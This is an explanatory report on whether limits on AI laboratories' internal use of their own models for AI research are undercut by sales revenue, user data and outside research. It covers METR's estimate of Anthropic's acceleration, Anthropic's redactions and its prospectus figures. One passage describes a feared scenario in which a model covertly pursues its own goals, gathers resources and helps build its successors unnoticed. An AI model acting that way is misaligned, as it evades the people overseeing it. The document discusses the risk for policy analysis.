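# How public AI products speed up AI research even when their developer limits internal use

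## Limits on internal use and the three channels they leave open

A limit on internal use is a pledge or rule that stops or caps a developer's use of its own AI models for AI research but does not restrict their sale. The idea gained support during 2026, as frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, handed more of their research and engineering to AI. Supporters hope to slow a process in which each generation of models helps to build the next. The developer still earns money from its models and collects data from the people who use them, and outsiders can still use the models for AI research. The limit's effect depends on how much progress continues through these three channels.

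Suppose a laboratory finishes training a model better than any other company's. It forbids its researchers and their automated agents to use the model for AI research, but puts the model on sale the next day.

The revenue channel is the route from product sales, and the investment they attract, to computing power for research and training. In March, for example, businesses and private subscribers pay a laboratory $1 billion for access to its model. Running the model for them costs $400 million in chips and electricity, and the remaining $600 million goes to salaries and renting more computing power. An investor who has seen the sales figures offers several billion dollars more. By the end of the month, the laboratory has signed a contract for a new data centre, where its researchers will run experiments they designed without the model's help.

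The usage-data channel is the route from users' prompts, ratings and accepted or rejected outputs to better models. For example, a programmer might keep the first half of a piece of generated code and rewrite the second, while another user marks an answer as useless. The developer stores these reactions where its terms of service allow, and its staff train the next version to produce more of what people kept and less of what they rejected. This doesn't violate a ban on internal use, because no researcher has asked the model for help.

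A university group also buys access in March. It has the model write and run two hundred small training experiments, one of which reveals a method that gets the same result with less computing. The group publishes the method, and the laboratory's researchers adopt it. A rival company uses the model to find faults in its own training software and then, against the terms of service, trains another model on the model's answers. Both cases belong to the outside-research channel, in which people outside the developer use a released model to do AI research.

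By the end of March, although every researcher has obeyed the rule, the laboratory has more computing power on order, better training data, and a research method that its own model helped to find. A rival has also narrowed the gap. The figures in this example are invented, and measuring the real effects would require evidence, but Jeremy Howard, cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed a very similar arrangement in June 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

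### How laboratories build models, and where AI helps

A large AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a computer feeds the model an example, such as a passage of text with the next word hidden, compares the model's prediction with the right answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve later predictions. The first and usually largest stage, pretraining, repeats this process on a huge amount of text and other data. In later stages, the developer trains the model on worked examples, human ratings and tasks that a program can check, so that it follows instructions and finishes jobs.

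Before paying for a large training run, researchers test ideas on small ones. They might change the structure of the network, the mixture of data or the rule that adjusts the weights. Most of these experiments yield nothing useful, and a laboratory needs to run many of them. Running a trained model is called inference, and every answer uses computing power, whether a customer or one of the laboratory's own researchers asked for it.

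Training, experiments and inference compete for the same specialised chips. The share used for training and experiments is called research compute. A laboratory can improve its models by using more research compute or by improving algorithmic efficiency, which means finding methods that reach a given level of capability with less training compute. Sales mainly help the laboratory increase its research compute. AI can help improve algorithmic efficiency by writing experimental code, running the tests and analysing the results.

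Recursive self-improvement means AI systems helping to build better AI systems, which then help more with the next ones. Some writers use the phrase only for the end point of that process. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reserved it for a system that could design and develop its own successor without human help, and stated that the company had not reached that point. It also traced Anthropic's progress toward such a system, beginning in 2023, when staff started copying short snippets of code from chatbots. From 2025 they had agents that could write and edit whole files, and by mid-2026 the agents were running code themselves and delegating hours of work to other agents.

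Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, treats the phrase as covering a range. In a passage reproduced in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he puts routine uses at one end, such as writing code to filter training data, which AI companies have done for years. At the other end are models that build their successors with no human intervention or understanding. A ban on the whole range would forbid work that almost nobody considers dangerous, but banning only the far end would not restrict anything laboratories do today.

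Internal use means a developer's staff or automated agents using the developer's own models to do AI research and engineering. The models can be secret prototypes or versions on sale to the public.

### Why internal use became the target

Much of the concern about internal use goes back to an argument about secrecy in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, April 2025). The paper objected that policymakers were concentrating on publicly released models and neglecting what companies did with models before releasing them, or without releasing them at all. It defines "internal deployment" as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. This is narrower than internal use, which also includes a developer's own use of models it sells.

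Their reasoning starts from the fact that the most capable systems exist first inside the companies that make them. AI researchers do the scarcest and most valuable work in those companies. A company that can automate this work gets better models sooner and can then automate more of it, so whoever is ahead pulls further ahead. Selling the model would give competitors the same help. Stix and colleagues therefore expected that companies might cut back outside release at about the time their models became most useful for research. They particularly feared that a model covertly pursuing its own goals might gain resources and help build its successors before anyone noticed, and that a company might accumulate enough power, unobserved, to disrupt democratic government.

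The evidence for all this was thin in early 2025, and Stix and colleagues acknowledged that people outside the companies knew little about internal deployment. They cited Google, which was generating more than a quarter of its new code with AI, and forecasts by company leaders. They recommended tests for covert scheming before internal use, tiers of access for staff, oversight bodies and confidential disclosure to governments, but did not ask companies to stop using their models internally.

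Many researchers also expected secrecy. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people from frontier laboratories, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Twenty gave a clear answer on whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Ten of them expected the models to stay internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or gave another mixed answer.

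The interviewers had invited 182 people, found many of them through publications and workshops on self-improving AI, and asked early participants to suggest others. The proportions therefore describe a group with a particular interest in the subject and are weak evidence about the wider field. The participants' reasons are more useful. In 12 of the interviews, the argument for secrecy was that release would help competitors, and in ten it was that serving customers takes computing power away from research. One participant suggested that $100,000 of computing might do the work of $1 million in researchers' salaries, which would make research a better use of the chips than sales. In ten interviews, participants raised the need for money as a counterargument. A startup founder remarked that laboratories "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and have to show investors growing revenue.

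These two arguments about resources apply over different timescales. In the short term, a chip answering a customer cannot run an experiment. Over a year or two, serving customers pays for more chips than it uses, if the business is profitable or investors believe it will be. A limit on internal use also changes the comparison, because it removes the most valuable alternative to selling. Chips that would have run research assistants for the staff are free for customers, or for experiments that people design themselves.

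If companies had stopped selling their best models, a limit on internal use would have covered nearly everything those models could do for AI research. No customers would have paid for them or provided data by using them, and no outsiders would have used them for research. Interview participants also described an intermediate case, in which a company keeps its largest model private and sells smaller ones trained on its outputs, a technique called distillation. The company would keep much of its revenue and user data while giving outsiders a weaker research tool.

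By the summer of 2026, the concern had shifted from secrecy to speed. Fast Company Middle East's *The AI industry is rallying around open models* described how coding agents had noticeably sped up model releases at OpenAI and Anthropic. In August, the economics blog Noahpinion called the use of AI to design better AI the biggest question in the debate over "pacing", or deliberately slowing, AI development. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build its next generation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later published a measurement of this effect at Anthropic.

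### The proposals

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, has made the demand that comes closest to a limit on internal use alone. In *We must pressure AI companies*, a statement of 28 September, its policy director, Brakel (2026), backed a call by the United Nations human rights chief for countries to press companies to "immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement" until research has made it safe. Brakel does not define the term or mention sales, and the natural reading is that the demand covers only a company's use of AI in its own development work. Brakel's other requests go further and include binding independent oversight and investment in hardware verification, which could support a future agreement between the United States and China.

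Greg Casar, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would outlaw superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules in place, with prison terms of up to 20 years for people who tried to get around it. Such a pause would affect all three channels, because extra money, data or outside ideas are of little use to a laboratory that is not allowed to develop a better model. In November Casar called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement alone, a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026).

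How far the narrow ban would extend beyond a developer's own use depends on its wording. If it forbade anyone to use AI to build better AI, it would apply to an American startup doing so with a model bought from someone else, and would close part of the outside-research channel. If it covered only developers' use of their own models, it would not apply to that startup. Either version would allow ordinary sales and the collection of user data. It is similarly unclear how far a bill planned by another House Democrat, Ro Khanna, would extend. Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that the bill would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and would add criminal penalties.

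In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement dated July, 1,171 employees of the laboratories made a broader but milder request, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The Decoder pointed out that the signatories want the ability to slow development, not a stop or a pause. Their request covers every company and country at the frontier because they believe that competition keeps each one from slowing down alone. It could therefore cover a rival that does its research with a purchased model. It does not cover sales, so companies could keep using their revenue to buy chips even if a government paced automated research across the whole industry.

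On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) announced several voluntary steps by Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including a brief limit on internal use. For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. The pledge covers only the new model, so researchers can keep using its predecessor. Amodei would like legislation to set a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), the company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and recently paused the general release of new frontier models. The pause affects sales, but models already on the market remain available.

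Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants laboratories to stop altogether, considered the pledge almost worthless. He calculated that if six more generations of Claude remain before a point of no return, six waits of 14 days would delay it by 84 days. He called even this estimate optimistic, partly because it assumes no progress during each wait. That assumption can fail in the hypothetical laboratory. During those two weeks, older models still do research inside the company, and any model on sale still brings in money and data.

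### What counts as undercutting a limit

A limit is undercut to the extent that the progress it was meant to prevent happens anyway, at the same laboratory or at another. Measuring this takes three quantities, all for the same period. Let A be the progress that would occur with no limit, B the progress that the limit's supporters intended to allow, and C the progress that actually occurs under it. The supporters hoped to prevent A − B. The share of this that happens anyway is

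(C − B) / (A − B).

Suppose that, without a limit, one year would bring as much progress as 24 months at the old, unassisted rate. Supporters expect the limit to reduce that to 12 months' worth, but the year brings 15 because outside groups publish useful methods and the laboratory uses its spare computing power for extra experiments. The limit prevents nine months' worth of progress instead of the expected 12, so the undercut share is 3/12, or a quarter.

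The answer depends on B, and supporters of a limit want different things. Some want only to remove the extra speed that AI gives to research. They expected the progress that people make with ordinary funding to continue anyway, so for them the revenue channel undercuts the limit only where it makes up for lost speed, for example if the laboratory sells the computing power that its researchers can no longer use and buys more chips with the proceeds. Others want time for safety research to catch up, and might have hoped to limit the year's progress to six months' worth. With the same 15 months of actual progress, half of what they wanted to prevent would have happened.

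C also has to cover all frontier laboratories. If one laboratory slows down and a competitor uses its product to take its place a month later, measuring only the first laboratory would greatly overstate the overall slowdown.

Pace is how much AI capability improves in a month, and acceleration is how much that monthly improvement grows. A laboratory whose models gain two points on some scale every month is moving at a steady pace, while one whose models gain two points, then three, then four is accelerating. People who fear recursive self-improvement mainly fear acceleration, because each better model shortens the work on the next. A limit on internal use could end the acceleration and still leave a pace that many people would find too fast.

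Waiting periods are meant to limit acceleration. If each generation must wait 14 days before helping with the next, and each needs its immediate predecessor's help, there can be at most 26 generations a year, however quickly the models work. A 90-day wait would allow four. In practice, older models keep helping during the wait, so these limits are not strict. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models the effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and applying to every incremental improvement, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept to it throughout, would postpone it by about two weeks. The six-week delay in pretraining would postpone it by only two or three days, because it happens once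 and research continues in the meantime. All of these estimates are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland calls it generous to assume that the wait would apply to every incremental improvement.

Sales can also accelerate progress, even with no internal use. A better model earns more money, which the developer can spend on computing power to help build a still better one. This cycle is slow because a data centre takes a year or more to build, whereas a new model can start helping researchers the day it is finished. Whether the cycle could keep progress accelerating under a limit on internal use depends on how much improvement each additional chip brings, which growth models of AI research are designed to estimate.

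## The speed-up that internal use gives Anthropic

Limiting a developer's internal use of AI can at most remove the speed-up that this use provides. The most detailed public estimate of that speed-up is for Anthropic, where METR spent eleven weeks studying company data and interviewing staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI assistance explained most of the increase. The estimate has a wide margin of error, and Anthropic removed much of the supporting evidence before publication.

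### How METR measured the acceleration

About two and a half full-time-equivalent METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It accepted no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models. For these models, the assessment therefore relies on test results that Anthropic supplied.

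The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI created to combine many benchmarks into one scale. A single benchmark is a poor guide over several years because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. ECI estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so researchers can compare old models tested on easy benchmarks with new models tested on hard ones.

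METR found that AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. For models that Anthropic never released, METR used the date when most employees got access. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before that.

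The unreleased models affected the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier estimate, in the document Anthropic published with one of its smaller Haiku models, was about 1.7. Based on public models alone, someone could argue that progress jumped once, in the spring of 2026, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The newer internal models make a lasting change in that rate more plausible.

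The confidence interval allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of which models to include. The estimate also depends on how the difficulty of tasks is assumed to be distributed. When METR changed that assumption, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

When METR included models from all developers, its estimate was 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the gap between this and the estimate for Anthropic. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Only the first would be a reason to lower the estimate for Anthropic. The company also had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which makes its later progress look faster by comparison. Its newest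 models get close to full marks on more and more of the benchmarks, so the scores have become a less useful measure of how good they are.

METR's overall judgement of "about twice as fast" also draws on evidence that it could not publish. Most of the team agreed with the judgement, but METR wrote that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising. The judgement covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. Progress may have been slower on messier work, which makes up a good deal of research and includes deciding which experiment to try after the last one failed.

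Even so, the result surprised people who follow the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A laboratory can speed up without help from AI if it expands its training runs faster than before, hires more people or finds an unusually productive method. METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute and was confident that they did not explain the change. Training compute had already been growing before the acceleration, so it could have explained the acceleration only if it had started growing faster.

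METR found the other causes harder to assess. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that coding a single idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments never happened, and that researchers now tested far more ideas with AI. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI. METR concluded that other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

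The 80% refers to the extra speed, not to all of Anthropic's progress. METR calls it a guess with substantial uncertainty. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted the reasons behind the guess. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version. Readers can follow how METR dismissed training compute as a cause, but they cannot check how it weighed AI against hiring.

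Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, names reinforcement learning as another possible cause of some of the recent speed-up. In reinforcement learning, a developer trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. Davidson thinks this technique led to more progress for the same amount of research effort. That part of the speed-up would have occurred whether people or machines wrote the code.

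The most direct challenge to the 80% concerns computing power for experiments, which is separate from the large runs that train finished models. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a laboratory whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips, because otherwise their ideas wait in a queue. Tadepalli borrows a formula from Greenblatt:

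progress in algorithms ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

If AI makes research labour four times as productive and the laboratory uses the same chips, algorithms improve about 2.1 times as fast. If the laboratory also quadruples the chips for experiments, algorithms improve four times as fast. In this formula, labour contributes 55% of the combined gain and chips contribute 45%. Dividing METR's 80% in the same proportions attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI assistance and 36% to the additional chips.

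Tadepalli infers from Anthropic's incentives that it added chips. If chips were too scarce or expensive for the company to expand its supply in proportion, AI's share would be higher than 44%. The accounting is also partly a matter of choice, since the added chips would have been much less useful without AI to fill them with experiments. But separating the chips from the AI assistance still matters, because a limit on internal use would remove only the assistance.

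### What a doubling implies about research labour

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than a doubling of research labour. Cotra estimates how much more in three steps.

A model's capability depends on its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms. If the two contributed equally to past progress and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double, because (1 + 3) / (1 + 1) = 2. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it.

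Better algorithms require both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that these matter about equally, so progress in algorithms grows with the square root of labour if computing power for experiments stays the same. A laboratory would then need four times the labour to double its progress.

Finally, faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Each further improvement takes more work, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that after several months, this would take ten times the labour, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day. If Anthropic also expanded its computing power for experiments, as Tadepalli supposes, it would need a smaller increase in labour.

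An old objection to recursive self-improvement is that faster researchers would soon be stuck waiting for chips. Davidson thinks METR's result rules out the strongest versions of this objection, because Anthropic has already roughly doubled its pace without running into such a limit. Chips could still become a bottleneck later. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis too.

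For now, AI provides nearly all of this help by assisting people. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", early results suggesting that it might soon.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether a conclusion depended on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

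Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a cofounder, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check, but wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This explanation is plausible, since any competitor would value a list of the methods that had worked best. It also suits Anthropic's commercial interests. METR reported the explanation without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.

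METR also disclosed that, partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies by criticising redactions.

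In a public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude was producing a "large majority" of the code it merged into its products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). It added that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of two. METR also read the private version, in which, Brinsa reports, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", though the latter was accurate.

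In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also judged that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration overall.

As Cotra describes Anthropic's safety policy, the company counts progress as "dramatically accelerated" when capabilities are improving twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the automation of research is a plausible cause. In the documents for its stock market listing, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra believes that it already has. Anthropic and Cotra could disagree about the baseline as well as the current pace. METR compared the past year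 with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic progressed faster during some earlier stretch, the ratio to that stretch would be lower.

### Code, surveys and evidence from other laboratories

Before METR's assessment, much of the public evidence was about how quickly Anthropic's staff worked. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per person was steady from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025 and rose faster in 2026, as Claude took over more of the coding.

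Anthropic called the eightfold increase in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it counts lines and ignores their quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the increase implies for research output. If a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, standard economic models all suggest that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. The assumption that a line is worth as much as before is easy to doubt, since an agent can produce a long program where a person would have written a short one.

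Anthropic relied on a survey in its February 2026 risk report to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the survey weak evidence for it, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were framed problematically. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before it automated all of it.

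The wording of a question can change what people report. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much more value they created with AI, and distinguished this from how long the same tasks would have taken without it. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an elaborate interactive display of some data in an hour. Building it by hand would have taken far longer, but without AI the researcher might never have made it. AI saves a lot of time on such a task but may add little value.

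This is one reason to treat Anthropic's most striking staff figure with caution. In informal Slack polls, where employees voted with emoji, they reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average in October. This is close to Cotra's estimate of a tenfold increase in labour, but METR regarded the polls as very loose evidence. Even an accurate figure would cover only part of the research process, since an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still wait days for a training run and then yield nothing useful.

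OpenAI has reported how much it spends on coding agents per researcher. This spending is a sign of how heavily staff rely on the agents, but it measures an input to research, not how much faster the models improve.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The model Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

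In an interview published on 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in DeepMind's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The situation may have changed since October, or Kavukcuoglu may have used the term to mean ordinary help with research. The October report included measurements, so it is the better evidence for the period it covers. It is also a reason not to apply METR's figure for Anthropic to the whole industry.

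### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff sometimes have a model long before the public does. The clearest case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6, and withheld from general release until June. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access, mainly so that they could find and fix security flaws in important software. Anthropic's employees had the model even earlier, and the company marks the start of their access separately from the announcement in its chart of code written per person.

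Staff used the model for engineering work and tested it on tasks from AI research. In one test, Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, while Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026, Tom's Hardware reported. This result on a test task does not mean that Anthropic's training runs became 52 times cheaper. But faster training code lets a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips. For those weeks, ordinary customers could not ask the model for similar help.

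Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, this would literally mean that Anthropic was indifferent between keeping its AI tools and giving them up in exchange for technical employees who did four hours of work in every hour, including thinking and meetings. Redwood Research considered this very unlikely. METR's later finding makes a large effect on labour easier to believe, at least for the October models, but it does not confirm the fourfold figure for the spring.

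Mythos Preview was a large step forward. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of its benchmark scores, considers whether the model's size might explain the jump. Leaked information suggested that the model belonged to a new class, larger than Anthropic's Opus models, and a one-off increase in training compute could have produced a temporary jump. Anthropic might also have optimised the model more heavily for the benchmarks it uses internally. METR's autumn data on later internal models support a lasting change in the trend rather than a purely temporary jump.

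Outsiders who eventually get the same model may still be at a disadvantage. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that AI companies devote something like 10,000 times as much computing power to using their models as members of the public can. That was an offhand estimate, but an AI company can clearly run many more copies of a model, for longer, than most university groups could afford.

In spring 2026, Anthropic restricted sales of its best model, Mythos Preview, while its own staff used it freely, which is the opposite of limiting internal use. Anthropic has since pledged to wait 14 days after training before using a frontier model for research. That wait would have changed little, because staff could still have used Mythos Preview for research for more than a month before its general release.

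## Anthropic's accounts: how sales pay for computing power

In 2026, Anthropic's customers paid for all the computing power the company was using, for research as well as for sales. A year earlier, sales had not covered the cost, and investors paid the rest. Investors' money now backs contracts for far more computing power than current sales could pay for.

The evidence comes from Anthropic's preparations to sell shares to the public. The prospectus it filed on 26 October, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), covered the first half of the year. A week later, Anthropic filed an amendment that added unaudited third-quarter accounts and a total for future contracts that it had at first left blank, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

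### Where a dollar of sales goes

The figures below are in billions of dollars and come from the filings, as reported by Rijo and in Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*. The first-quarter compute expense and operating result are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 | 33.2 |
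| Compute and infrastructure expense | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 | 18.8 |
| Operating result | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 | −1.3 |

In the third quarter, Anthropic recorded $1.03 of operating costs for every dollar of revenue, an operating loss of 3 cents. About 58 cents went on compute and infrastructure. Half of that, 29 cents, was for capacity rented at short notice, at a much higher price than Anthropic pays under its multi-year contracts. Another 12 cents covered a programme that matches donations, a cost the company recorded without paying out cash. Salaries, marketing and everything else came to 33 cents.

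Anthropic's revenue includes money that goes to cloud providers, so it overstates what the company can spend on chips. When a bank buys access to Claude through Amazon's cloud service, for example, Anthropic counts the bank's whole payment as revenue and records Amazon's share as a sales and marketing cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

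The 58 cents pay for the chips used to serve customers, to train new models and run experiments, and to run Claude for Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic does not publish how much goes to each use. Sacra therefore warns against treating the gap between revenue and compute expense as the profit on serving customers. Before other costs, that profit must be larger than the gap, because some of the compute expense pays for research.

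### Why the net loss is so large

Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, about 80 times its operating loss. About $94.3 billion of the net loss was a non-cash loss from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar agreements with investors.

A convertible note is a loan that an investor can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $100 on these terms and the share price then triples, so the investor could claim shares worth $300. Accounting rules treat the extra $200 as an increase in what the company owes, and the company records it as an expense, even though no money has left the company and it has become more valuable.

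The investor records the corresponding gain. Amazon, for example, reported a $12.3 billion increase in one quarter, primarily from its Anthropic stock, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Cape Fear Advisors also found a similar gap of roughly $40 billion between OpenAI's operating loss and its net loss. The operating result and cash flow are better guides than the net result to whether sales can pay for chips.

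### Customers' money and investors' money

In the first nine months of 2025, Anthropic spent $4.4 billion on compute and infrastructure and had revenue of $2.5 billion. Even if it had spent all its revenue on computing, investors would have had to supply another $1.8 billion and cover all salaries. In the last quarter of that year, Anthropic still earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on infrastructure, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). By the second quarter of 2026 it was earning $2.08, but the expensive short-term rentals reduced this to $1.72 in the third quarter.

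Anthropic's operations used $2 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2025 but generated $6.6 billion in the same months of 2026, after paying for computing, including research, and other running costs. The company spent only $482 million on its own equipment in the first half of 2026. Sales therefore paid for the research compute that Anthropic used in 2026.

However, Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares, which uses no cash but reduces existing shareholders' stakes in the company. In this sense, investors still pay part of the researchers' wages.

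Investors have paid for little of Anthropic's spending. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. At the end of September it held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, and could borrow another $14.8 billion. In November it sold shares to the public for the first time, raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Some of this went to existing shareholders, who were to supply about 3% of the shares under the terms in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Afterwards the company probably had more than $200 billion.

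EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic listed infrastructure, operating costs and staff among the possible uses of the new money. Anthropic has paid for the chips it uses today with revenue from customers, and investors' money lets it commit to paying for chips that have not been made yet.

### How expected sales bring in investment

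Investors funded AI laboratories before the laboratories had much to sell. Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, and Anthropic raised $124 million in 2021, the year it was founded. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and it found a mass market within weeks, which changed how much investors thought a better model could earn. In January 2023, Microsoft announced a further investment in OpenAI that press reports put at $10 billion.

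Anthropic's funding shows the same relationship on a larger scale. The last column of this table gives annualised revenue, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year.

| Date | Raised | Value of the company | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | $5.5 billion |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | $9 billion (end of 2025) |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | $47 billion |
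| November 2026 | $81.3 billion | $1.5 trillion | $80 billion (end of October) |

Sacra lists the funding rounds before November and estimates the last revenue figure. The revenue figures for the end of 2025 and for May come from the investment firm InterCapital. The September 2025 figure is that quarter's revenue multiplied by four. The final valuation comes from Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026).

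Within 14 months, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose about fifteenfold and its value about eightfold. Investors in 2025 were already paying for future growth. A better model attracts both customers and investors, so this doesn't prove that sales caused the investment. But investors had good reason to watch sales, which are harder to exaggerate than benchmark scores.

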